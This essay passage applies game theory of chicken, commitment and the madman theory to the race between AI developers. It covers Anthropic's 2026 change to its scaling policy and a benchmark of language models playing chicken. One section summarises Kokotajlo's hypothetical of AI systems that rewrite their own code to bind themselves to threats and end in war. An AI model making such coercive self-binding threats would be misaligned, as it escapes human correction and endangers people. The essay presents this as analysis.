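In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compares this tactic to burning a bridge behind one's own army. An enemy who thinks the army would retreat across the bridge may keep advancing, but once the bridge is gone, he faces an army that can only fight. Schelling also borrows the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, which holds responsible the party who could still have prevented a collision when the other no longer could. When both sides dread a collision, the party with that last chance also has to give way.

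A side can also commit itself by ensuring that it will lose something if it holds back. In the running example, where T is 1, R is 0, S is −1 and P is −10, suppose that a side loses an extra amount f whenever it holds back. Against a rival that races, it gets −1 − f by holding back and −10 by racing, so it is fully committed only if f is more than 9. A smaller loss still makes it more willing to race, and it should do so if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below (1 + f)/10. The last column of the table gives the result in the mixed equilibrium when both sides face the same loss.

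| Extra cost of holding back | Chance of the rival racing above which a side should yield | Chance that both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 9% |
| 5 | 60% | 36% |
| 8 | 90% | 81% |
| More than 9 | It should never yield | 100% |

A worse catastrophe makes it harder to commit in this way. If P is −100, the penalty for slowing down has to exceed 99, and it is hard to think of one nearly as bad as a disaster that ruins everyone.

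### How a commitment can fail

A commitment can deter a rival only if the rival sees it. In 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea, China tried to warn that it would fight rather than let them occupy the whole country. According to Schelling, the Americans either missed the message, misunderstood it or didn't believe it, and they left their forces badly exposed. China intervened as it had warned, but the warning had not stopped the American advance.

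The commitment also has to be hard to undo or explain away. The Western troops in West Berlin had no graceful way to retreat, which made their governments' commitment to that part of the city believable. The commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer, so when the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments were able to decide that it didn't require force. Schelling thinks the Soviets probably expected them to choose the safer interpretation.

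Finally, the commitment has to come before the opponent's. A driver who throws out his steering wheel after his opponent has done the same only makes the crash certain. A developer would be in that position if its rival signed an unbreakable contract to race and it signed its own the next day.

Even a well-timed commitment is useless if the rival can't yield. The Greek general Xenophon placed his army with its back to a ravine to deter an attack, but left his enemies an escape route when he had to charge them.

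### When both sides commit at once

If the first side to commit wins, both have a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could end in disaster, though it is about future AI systems bargaining with one another, not the companies that build them. It considers agents that care only about the consequences of their choices, not about how a situation arose. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to threats they believe.

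Whichever agent commits first can therefore make the other give in. Kokotajlo defines "first" by the order in which the agents learn of each other's commitments, which may differ from chronological order. If each commits before learning what the other has done, neither can back down. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each considers the other's demands bullying, and they end up in all-out war.

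With the payoffs of the running example, the temptation to commit is strong. Suppose a side expects its rival to commit soon, but to yield if it hears in time that the side has already committed. The side then does better to commit than to yield if the chance that the rival hears too late is below the side's resolve, which is about 18%. Kahn also saw the danger that both sides would commit, and a 1965 review of *On Escalation* in the New York Review of Books quotes his warning that governments may learn too late "that it is not feasible to stand firm on incompatible positions".

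Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit too soon. All of them would be better off if they learned more first, but each one gains by committing early, while it still knows little. Others object that people rarely make ruinous threats. He replies that an AI could bind itself just by changing its own code, and that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more confident that very capable agents would avoid the problem. Kokotajlo hopes they would but isn't sure, and he says he holds his own claims weakly.

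A waiting period might help, in which each side could see the other's commitment and then confirm or withdraw its own before either became binding. But this could start a new race over how to exploit the waiting period. An agent could also adopt a policy of cooperating with anyone who offers fair terms and resisting anyone who commits early to get more. This would remove the reward for committing first only if both sides agreed on what was fair, and the two systems in Kokotajlo's example did not.

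Companies and governments can't quickly change their own motives. They usually commit slowly and partly in public, so two rivals are less likely to commit to racing by accident at the same time. For the same reason, either would find it harder to convince the other that it could no longer stop.

### What could bind a developer or a government

Debt is the most plausible way for a developer to commit itself to racing. A developer that borrows to build data centres has to repay its lenders whether or not it trains a more capable model, and slowing down could cost it the revenue it needs. The debt could commit the developer even if it borrowed only to buy chips. Schelling points out that commitments can arise without anyone planning them. The United States became committed to defending Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, partly because the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many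 of his best troops there and they could not easily leave.

Building a data centre is hard to reverse, but its owner can use it for something other than racing. The same chips can run existing models, support safety research or be rented to other companies. Lenders can renegotiate, and even bankruptcy would harm a company far less than a global catastrophe would. Debt therefore probably belongs in the middle rows of the table, because it makes a developer bolder but still leaves it able to yield. If both rivals have borrowed heavily, this added boldness may be enough to make a joint race much more likely.

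Promises to investors are easier to break. A company that has promised investors it will build the most capable AI may see its share price fall if it slows down, and its board may replace a chief executive who stops. Either would hurt the people who make the decision. But the board can change the plan, and investors might want it to if they came to fear the next model.

Governments can also declare that they won't slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for pacing advances in AI so that safety work could keep up, and Sam Altman backed deliberate pacing and outside scrutiny. President Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) treats the exchange as part of a dispute about regulation and America's lead over China. The slogan is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify what the government would do, and Trump could abandon it without breaking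 any law.

Schelling thought that words alone rarely commit a government, although it can strengthen them by publicly staking its reputation on them. He interpreted Congress's 1955 resolution on defending Formosa, now Taiwan, as a ritual the United States used to bind itself deliberately. He thought the gesture would have lost its value if Congress had done the same for every small territory.

Some governments have written commitments into their own rules. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. The equivalent for AI would be a law that required development to continue and took away officials' power to halt it, though a legislature could still repeal that law.

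### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Withdrawing an earlier promise to stop might also persuade a company's rivals that it will race. Anthropic withdrew such a promise in February 2026.

Anthropic had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic wrote then that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the last version before the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model could dramatically speed up AI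 progress, for example, Anthropic would at least need security strong enough to stop states from stealing it.

The promise had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in the policy's second version, which said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate.

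Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments". Protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

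Anthropic's main reason is that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

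In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't settled whether the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the later safeguards. A RAND report describes the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

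Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, had pushed for the change for about a year. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. A company that must stop once it declares a model dangerous is under pressure to declare the model safe. Karnofsky says he felt that pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He also expects that a company pausing alone on ambiguous evidence would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

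Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in advance. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for the promise. Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic retreat openly than silently, but expects the retreat to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

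Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first. They thought an actual pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They became more favourable on a closer reading, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and partly because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that a company won't keep.

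These critics mostly describe a loss of trust, not an attempt to make rivals back down. Karnofsky responds to the worry that Anthropic was signalling it would defect first in a prisoner's dilemma. He denies that AI companies are now in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". A rival in a game of chicken would react that way, but so would a rival that intended to race regardless of what Anthropic did.

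In chicken, a promise to yield encourages the rival to race, so withdrawing one should strengthen a developer's position. But the developer still hasn't committed itself to racing, just as a driver who takes back a promise to swerve still has her steering wheel. Anthropic lists three further revisions of the policy by the end of May 2026, and Amodei called for pacing in September. If a company can drop a voluntary promise to stop because of competition, it could also drop a promise never to stop if it came to fear catastrophe.

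### Whether anyone has lost the power to stop

People who say that AI development can't be stopped may be describing a choice not to stop it. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks a long unilateral slowdown would be a bad idea for Anthropic on its merits, but he can imagine a future in which pausing alone to warn others would be its best option. So Anthropic could stop, but it has judged that it shouldn't promise to.

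Altman, Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind run several of the leading AI developers, and all four have warned about the dangers of AI. If they agreed to stop, it is hard to see who would force them to continue. Someone who thinks the race is inevitable could answer that much of their power comes from boards and investors who expect progress. A chief executive who stopped might be replaced, and the company might carry on. That makes stopping a personal risk for the chief executive, but the board and investors could still stop the company.

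Governments have even more power to stop, since they can pass laws that bind every developer in their territory. Schelling saw that the power to stop weakens a threat. He thought it would be hard to keep the Soviets from expecting an American government to reconsider at the last moment and give them "one more chance". A Chinese or American leader who claimed that the AI race was out of human hands would face the same doubt.

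Claims that a race is inevitable can still influence rivals who believe them. But a leader who uses such claims to win a game of chicken could start an avoidable race if the rival is playing a stag hunt.

### "We stop if you stop"

A developer or state that doesn't want to race can make a conditional commitment instead. Suppose each side can sign a pledge to hold back if the other signs too, and to race otherwise. If both sign, each gets R. If either refuses, both race and get P. In a stag hunt, R is the best outcome for both sides, so neither has a reason to refuse or to cheat afterwards. The pledge also removes the fear that would lead a side to race, because neither can end up holding back alone.

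A binding pledge would also work in chicken, because both sides stopping (R) is still better than both racing (P). Two such pledges are compatible even if both sides make them at once, because each triggers the other and both sides stop.

The weakness in chicken is the promise to race if the other side doesn't sign. The signer would do better to yield, and a rival that expects this can refuse to sign, race, and get T instead of R. It should hold out if it thinks the chance that the signer will really race is below

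(T − R)/(T − P).

This is 1/11, or about 9%, in the running example, and about 21% with the payoffs used earlier for a solo risk of 5% and a joint-race risk of 20%. To make a conditional offer work in chicken, a side therefore has to convince its rival that it might well race into a catastrophe, which is the problem the driver solved by throwing out his wheel. Even a rival that signs would gain T − R by cheating undetected.

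Anthropic's new policy includes milder conditional commitments. If the company has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safety measures and delay its own work for as long as that takes. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. The company doesn't threaten to race if others refuse, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds.

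Conditional commitments suit a stag hunt, but they may not be enough to get one side to act first. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. If every developer copied the old arrangement, all would begin with strong safeguards and none would have a reason to weaken them, whereas under the new one each could wait for the others to strengthen theirs first.

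The commitment that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead is more useful in chicken. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained. A rival that believed this would have less reason to fear yielding. With the same AI payoffs, yielding is worth −6.9 if the developer left in the race runs a 5% risk of catastrophe, but about −3 if that developer slows down enough to cut the risk to 1%. But the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so a rival could end it by catching up.

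## Whether it pays to look reckless or unafraid

A developer may win at chicken even if it could still stop, as long as its rival doubts that it would. Throwing out the steering wheel is one way to create that doubt. Another is to look like a driver who doesn't fear the crash, doesn't believe it will happen, or is too drunk to think about it.

### How much doubt is enough

In the running example, where T is 1, R is 0, S is −1 and P is −10, a side should yield if it thinks its rival is more than 10% likely to race. A developer therefore doesn't have to convince its rival that it is reckless. Even a rival that is 85% sure the developer would back down should yield, because a 15% chance of the developer racing is above the threshold.

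The threshold is only 1% for a rival that puts P at −100. With the AI payoffs used earlier for a solo risk of 5% and a joint-race risk of 20%, it is about 31%, so a vague impression of recklessness probably wouldn't be enough. A chicken player therefore wants its rival to be terrified of the catastrophe and to believe that the player is unafraid of it.

### Ellsberg's madman and Schelling's bloodshot eyes

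In March 1959 the strategist Daniel Ellsberg lectured in Boston on how to make ruinous threats believable. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes a game in which a victim resists or complies, and the blackmailer then accepts the answer or punishes it. Punishing also hurts the blackmailer, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg lists four ways to make it more believable. The blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. The first two are forms of commitment, while the last two change what the victim believes about the blackmailer's mind.

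A companion lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", developed the last idea. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) calls it the first and most complete statement of madman theory. One of the two kinds of useful madness Ellsberg described is unpredictability, which leads an opponent to think that the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". In the running example, a 1% chance would achieve nothing against a rival that put P at −10, but would just reach the threshold of one that put P at −100. Ellsberg likewise argued that unpredictability is most useful against a target that will tolerate only a very small risk of war.

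The other kind of madman is consistent but wants things his opponent wouldn't expect. He may be indifferent to losses in war, or care only about total victory. A developer that sincerely believed AI catastrophe was impossible would resemble him. Even if it calculated its interests as carefully as anyone else, its rival couldn't deter it by pointing to the danger.

Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. According to History News Network, he also spoke on blackmail and madness to Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard. Kissinger later worked for Richard Nixon, who gave the madman theory its name, but Ellsberg doesn't believe that Nixon got the idea from him. Nixon reportedly told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he "might do anything to stop the war", and predicted that Ho Chi Minh would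 be in Paris begging for peace within two days, but the war went on for years.

Schelling argued more generally that it can be rational to want to be less than fully rational. If a man at the door threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling also thought of rationality as a collection of separate abilities, including mundane ones such as hearing, receiving messages and controlling one's own agents. Lacking one of these abilities can help a person resist a threat, for example because he can't hear it.

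An AI developer that closed the team testing its models for dangerous abilities would be less likely to learn that it should stop. A rival that knew this would have more reason to yield. In a game of chicken, neglecting safety research can therefore strengthen a developer's bargaining position as well as save it time.

### When both sides cultivate the doubt

Suppose a side can acquire a false reputation for being 20% likely to race whatever happens, and doing so does not itself reduce its payoff. If its rival has no such reputation, the rival yields, and the side's payoff rises to 1 from an average of −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. If the rival does have one, acquiring one too raises the side's payoff from −1 to 0. Each side therefore gains by pretending, whatever the other does.

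If both sides successfully pretend to be reckless, each thinks the other too likely to race, so both hold back. This outcome is better than the mixed equilibrium, but it depends on the reputations being false. If each side really is 20% likely to race regardless, both race 4% of the time, compared with 1% in the mixed equilibrium. At 30% each, both race 9% of the time.

Whether it pays to look reckless or unafraid also depends on whether each side believes the other's act. A leader who thinks his own act is convincing, but sees through his rival's, will expect the rival to yield. If he is 95% sure of this, he should race. If both leaders reason this way, both race and they collide, even though neither is mad.

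Pretending to be fearless is also less convincing when many leaders do it. Suppose that 2% of leaders would race no matter what, and that nine in ten of those dismiss the danger in public. If only one in ten of the other leaders dismisses it, a rival that hears a dismissal should raise its estimate of the chance that the leader is fearless from 2% to about 16%, which is enough to make the rival yield. But if half of the other leaders dismiss the danger too, the estimate rises only to about 3.5%, and the rival can ignore the dismissal. A leader who still wants to look fearless has to do something a frightened one wouldn't dare to do, such as releasing a powerful system before testing is finished, which creates real danger.

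Acharya and Grillo, whose bargaining model McManus summarises, reach a more favourable conclusion about feigning madness. They find that a rational leader can sometimes get a better bargain by imitating a "crazy" player, defined as one who makes unreasonable demands and always chooses the most aggressive option. McManus points out that this result depends on that narrow definition of madness and on particular assumptions about how the bargaining works.

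### What chicken predicts about AI developers

If AI developers were playing chicken and knew it, they would have reason to understate the risk in public, hide their own doubts, and promote people who worry less. If the −10 for a joint race stands for a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −100, a chief executive who put that chance below 1% would prefer a joint race to yielding, and so would race whatever the rival did. A board that believed the chance was 10% could gain by appointing such a person and making sure the rival knew. If both boards did so, both companies would race, and each would get −10 by the boards' own estimate. Voters who choose a president for toughness could make the same mistake.

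Whether a chicken player would hide evidence of danger is less clear. Suppose a developer publishes a test result that lowers its rival's estimate of P from −10 to −20. The rival should now yield if it thinks the developer is more than 5% likely to race, which is half the earlier threshold. But the rival can see that the result also gives the developer a reason to stop. If the rival's estimate of the chance that the developer races falls from 12% to 6%, the rival should still yield. If it falls to 4%, the rival should race. A chicken player therefore does best by publishing the alarming result while seeming just as likely to race as before.

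Leaders who seem unafraid may not be pretending. Suppose that five groups are able to build a dangerous system, and they put the risk of building it alone at 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 20%. With the AI payoffs used earlier, building alone is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 9.1%. Two of the groups go ahead, and their average estimate is 6%, compared with 12% across all five. The builders seem complacent because only groups with low estimates choose to build. This selection would happen even without rivals, so the confidence of AI leaders is weak evidence that they are in a game of chicken.

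A leader who only pretends to be unafraid will privately fund safety work and may welcome a verified agreement to stop. Such a leader would learn little from new evidence of danger, but it could change the mind of one who races because the risk seems small.

Bargaining can favour fearless people even when nobody is faking fearlessness. McManus describes a model by Little and Zeitzoff in which preferences evolve over generations. "Irrationally tough" types reject low offers even when fighting would be worse for them, and they may spread because others offer them better terms. If investors and boards reward AI developers for winning confrontations, tough developers could become more common in a similar way.

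### What AI leaders have said about catastrophe

The public record doesn't fit the prediction well, because a driver who wanted the other car to swerve would be unlikely to announce that he thought the game could kill him. Amodei and Musk put the risk at 10% or more, Altman has said that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible". In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Even Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the danger of losing control of AI.

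One reply is that these warnings are meant to make others yield. As the example of the test result showed, frightening a rival can work, provided the person giving the warning still seems likely to race. Someone who puts the odds of catastrophe at 10% and keeps building has given fairly good evidence that he will race. A rival might find him more alarming than a leader who had never thought about the danger, because further arguments about the risk are unlikely to stop him. But AI leaders often add that they would like the whole industry to slow down, as Amodei did when he called for pacing in September 2026. That makes them look reluctant to race, so rivals are less likely to yield.

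A developer that warns about AI may also be asking a regulator to restrain everyone. In the running example, such a rule would give both sides 0. Without it, if one developer races and the other yields, the one that races gets 1 and the other gets −1. A developer that expects this outcome should want the rule only if it thinks it has less than an even chance of prevailing. In chicken, therefore, developers who expect to lose should ask for regulation, and confident ones should resist it. In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, every developer prefers joint restraint to a joint race. Warnings from the heads of leading companies fit those two games better, unless these leaders privately doubt that their rivals would yield.

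Altman also loses little by calling a risk "not zero", and a company may gain from such talk if it makes the product sound powerful or reassures employees who worry about safety. These audiences may matter more to a chief executive than any rival does. However, he would have lost just as little by denying the danger, and someone playing chicken would have had a reason to deny it.

The statements are therefore decent evidence that the heads of these companies aren't deliberately bluffing one another, but much weaker evidence about whether the payoffs are those of chicken. Developers could face those payoffs and still say what they think because they haven't seen the situation that way, care about being honest, or have to persuade a legislature. The odds they state are also usually for catastrophe from AI in general, whereas chicken depends on how much racing adds to the risk.

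Governments may behave differently. Donald Trump said in 2016 that "we need unpredictability" in foreign policy, and in 2018 he joked that the risk of dealing with a madman was Kim Jong Un's problem. He later claimed that an approach others had called crazy had brought North Korea into negotiations. A leader who values a reputation for unpredictability might see publicly admitting fear of AI as a concession.

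### Whether madmen win concessions

Talmadge and Seitz (2025), in *Why Trump’s madman act doesn’t work*, use chicken to explain why leaders might act like madmen. The driver of a larger car normally has the advantage because a collision would hurt her less. But if the driver of the smaller car is drunk, he may not notice the difference and may even accelerate, so she swerves. Talmadge and Seitz conclude that leaders as different as Nikita Khrushchev and Muammar Gaddafi tried the madman approach, mostly without success.

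Whether looking mad helps a leader may depend on the kind of madness. McManus distinguishes leaders who seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally from those who seem to act without weighing the consequences, for example in a fit of anger. She also asks whether an opponent sees the madness as limited to one issue or as part of the leader's character.

| How the leader seems to decide | Mad only about some things | Mad about everything |
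|---|---|---|
| Rationally, but with extreme preferences | Helpful (Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis) | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) |
| Sometimes without weighing consequences | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) | Harmful (Gaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

In September 1938, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". Later that month, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. McManus argues that British officials gave way partly because they believed, or at least hoped, that Hitler was extreme only about uniting Germans. If they had expected him to keep making demands, a concession would have gained them little. McManus chose these four cases to illustrate the theory, and other factors affected each outcome, so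 the cases show that the argument is plausible but do not test it.

The running example shows why a general reputation for madness can fail. Suppose the rival fears that a mad winner will make further demands, so that yielding is worth −6 instead of −1. The rival should then yield only if it thinks the other side is more than 20% likely to race. If yielding is worth −9, the threshold is 50%. Becoming more frightening may therefore make a side's rival less willing to yield, even though the rival takes its threats more seriously.

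AI makes this problem worse, because when a careful developer yields to a reckless one, the reckless one builds the dangerous system alone. As the earlier AI example showed, a developer that thinks its rival is careless will accept a much riskier joint race before it yields. A developer that wants others to yield should therefore look determined to race if challenged and careful if left alone. This is hard to do, because closing a safety team or mocking the danger would suggest carelessness in both situations.

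The economist Sandeep Baliga makes a similar point about presidents in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security*. Others have no reason to comply with a leader who might do something crazy even if they do. The "madman" has to be clever enough to accommodate them when he gets his way. Baliga adds that North Korea noticed what happened to Gaddafi, who gave up his nuclear programme and later died in an uprising.

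The largest test of the theory counts against it. *Crazy Like a Fox* (McManus 2020) measures leaders' reputations for madness by how news reports described them. Its analysis of deterrence uses 62,384 observations of whether one country's leader started a militarised dispute with another's in a given year. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as leaders with none, and the increase was much larger for leaders with a strong reputation.

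The other part measures whether the target responded with military action of its own in 759 disputes that had already begun. Targets did so about 42% of the time, and were more likely to when the leader who had started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation made resistance less likely, but only if the leader's country had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military strength. This is roughly like a game of chicken in which the driver of the smaller car seems drunk. McManus argues that a reputation for madness generally fails because opponents resist if they don't trust a madman to leave them alone afterwards.

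These results are somewhat tentative, because only about 2% of the leaders who started the disputes, around 14 cases, had a strong reputation for madness. The effect of a strong reputation on resistance also becomes small and statistically insignificant when McManus averages reputations over five years. And a leader may get a reputation for madness by starting disputes with countries that were going to resist anyway, though the study does allow for recent disputes. Contrary to what their reputation suggests, leaders whom the press described as strongly mad were less likely than others to respond with military action when challenged.

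### Experiments with people and with language models

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who looks mad. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius*, ran five survey experiments and found that perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. It also did the leader significant political damage at home, which could cancel out the benefit. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had found. For an AI company, the equivalent of a domestic audience is its staff, customers and regulators, any of whom might turn against a chief executive who seemed not to care about disaster.

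McManus cites several psychological studies of ordinary negotiations in which people won concessions by showing anger or by switching unpredictably between emotions. But the people who gave way in those studies had little to lose, and they didn't have to live with a dangerous winner afterwards.

Laboratory experiments on chicken date back at least to 1966, when Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah reported that people playing the game repeatedly cooperated more when the crash was worse. The formula for the mixed equilibrium predicts the same, as long as the other payoffs don't change. But players in a laboratory game normally see the same table of payoffs, so neither can easily persuade the other that the crash doesn't frighten him. We can therefore learn more from these experiments about how people respond to a known danger than about whether it helps to seem unaware of one.

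In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, 379 of which had the structure of chicken. They used another model, GPT-5.1, to write the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks, and in the main test each model played against itself. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 77% of the chicken scenarios, compared with 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The 77% figure probably overstates how often both sides yielded, because an outcome in which only one yields often has the same total payoff.

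| Model | Best total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Best total payoff in chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% |

DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always chose the selfish option in the prisoner's dilemma but seldom did so in chicken. Cobben and colleagues suggest that the catastrophic result of a collision deterred them. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best total payoff about 11 percentage points less often, on average across the two games.

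To try to improve the outcomes, the researchers let players exchange messages before choosing in one version and sign contracts in another. In chicken, the share of games ending in a collision instead rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models often went straight when the prompt told them that the other player would swerve. Going straight is the best choice for a player who believes this, but the two collide if both believe it. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model gains by seeming reckless, but the results suggest that seeming sure to yield is dangerous, at least when each player has been told that the other will yield.

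## Which side yields, and what follows

In chicken one side should yield, but if the two sides are alike, the payoffs don't determine which. Differences between them may decide it. The side with less resolve should give way first as the risk rises, and a side that moves second should yield to a rival that has already committed itself. A shared convention can also settle the matter, such as a rule that whoever arrived first goes ahead. These factors can conflict. For example, a developer with less resolve than its rival should still win if it binds itself to racing before the rival has acted.

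### The mixed equilibrium and the more fearful side

The mixed equilibrium is stranger, because the side that fears catastrophe more can race more often. If T is 1, R is 0 and S is −1, as in the running example, and the bolder side values a joint race at −10 while the more fearful side values it at −100, the more fearful side races 10% of the time and the bolder side only 1%.

This happens because a side randomises only when racing and holding back are worth the same to it, and that depends on how often its rival races. The fearful side has so much to lose that a 1% chance of meeting a racer makes it indifferent. The bolder side is indifferent only if its rival races 10% of the time. How often each side races therefore depends on its rival's fear, not its own. If the fearful side valued a joint race at −1,000, it would still race 10% of the time, but the bolder side would race only 0.1% of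 the time.

| | Bolder side (P = −10) | More fearful side (P = −100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it races | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that it races alone | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| Average payoff | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Resolve | 18% | 2% |

The fearful side ends up racing alone eleven times as often as the bolder side and does better on average. In a contest of rising risk, however, it would give in first.

This is a poor forecast, because an indifferent side has no reason to race at exactly the rate that keeps its rival indifferent, and small departures from that rate grow. If the bolder side raced 2% of the time instead of 1%, the fearful side would do best never to race, and then the bolder side would do best always to race. Learning from experience has the same result. If both sides begin by racing half the time and each moves towards whichever choice gives it the better outcome, the fearful side cuts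 back much faster, because joint races hurt it more, and the bolder side is soon racing alone.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a rule for choosing between equilibria that also favours the bolder side. For each equilibrium, the rule multiplies what each side would lose if it alone departed, then selects the equilibrium with the larger product. The product is 1 × 99 if the bolder side races and the fearful one yields, and 1 × 9 if the fearful side races and the bolder one yields.

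The mixed equilibrium is still useful for working out how sure a side must be, before it races, that its rival will yield. It is much less useful for predicting how often anyone will race, which casts doubt on the earlier result that a worse catastrophe makes joint races rarer. In a one-sided equilibrium, the racer keeps racing however bad a joint race would be, because it expects its rival to yield.

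### Conventions about who gives way

Biologists call the same game hawk-dove. Two animals want something worth v, and the loser of a fight over it suffers harm c, which is greater than v. On average, two hawks get (v − c)/2 each and two doves get v/2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets v and the dove gets nothing. If the animals can't see any difference between themselves, the population is stable when a share v/c plays hawk.

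John Maynard Smith, who brought the game into biology with George Price in the early 1970s, saw that a visible difference between the animals can change this even if it doesn't affect the payoffs. Suppose one animal already occupies the territory, and every animal follows the rule "fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder". An intruder that broke the rule would start a fight and, on average, lose more than it gained. An owner that broke it would give up half of v for nothing. The opposite rule is just as stable, and in one species of spider the occupant leaves when an invader turns up. Because nobody fights under either rule, each animal gets 6 on average when v is 12 and c is 18, compared with 2 in the mixed population.

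People behave somewhat like this too. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), groups of ten or twelve students played the game for two minutes at a time, switching freely between hawk and dove. A hawk earned 15 against a dove, which earned 3. Two doves earned 9 each, and two hawks earned nothing. For half of each session, everyone in a group played everyone else, and the share of hawks settled close to the two-thirds that the mixed equilibrium predicts. For the other half, the researchers split the group into two teams without telling the students, and matched them only with members of the other team. One team moved clearly towards hawk and the other towards dove, although the doves then earned a fifth of what the hawks did. The randomly assigned starting choices helped to predict which team would move towards hawk.

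Two AI developers, or two states, can always tell which of them is which, so a one-sided outcome is a more natural prediction than the mixed equilibrium. But the students in the experiment had time to adjust, and a collision cost them only a little money. Oprea and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with only 10 to 16 rounds, where play came close to a one-sided outcome in just 14% of cases. Competitors who can't risk even one joint race would need a convention about which side yields before they start.

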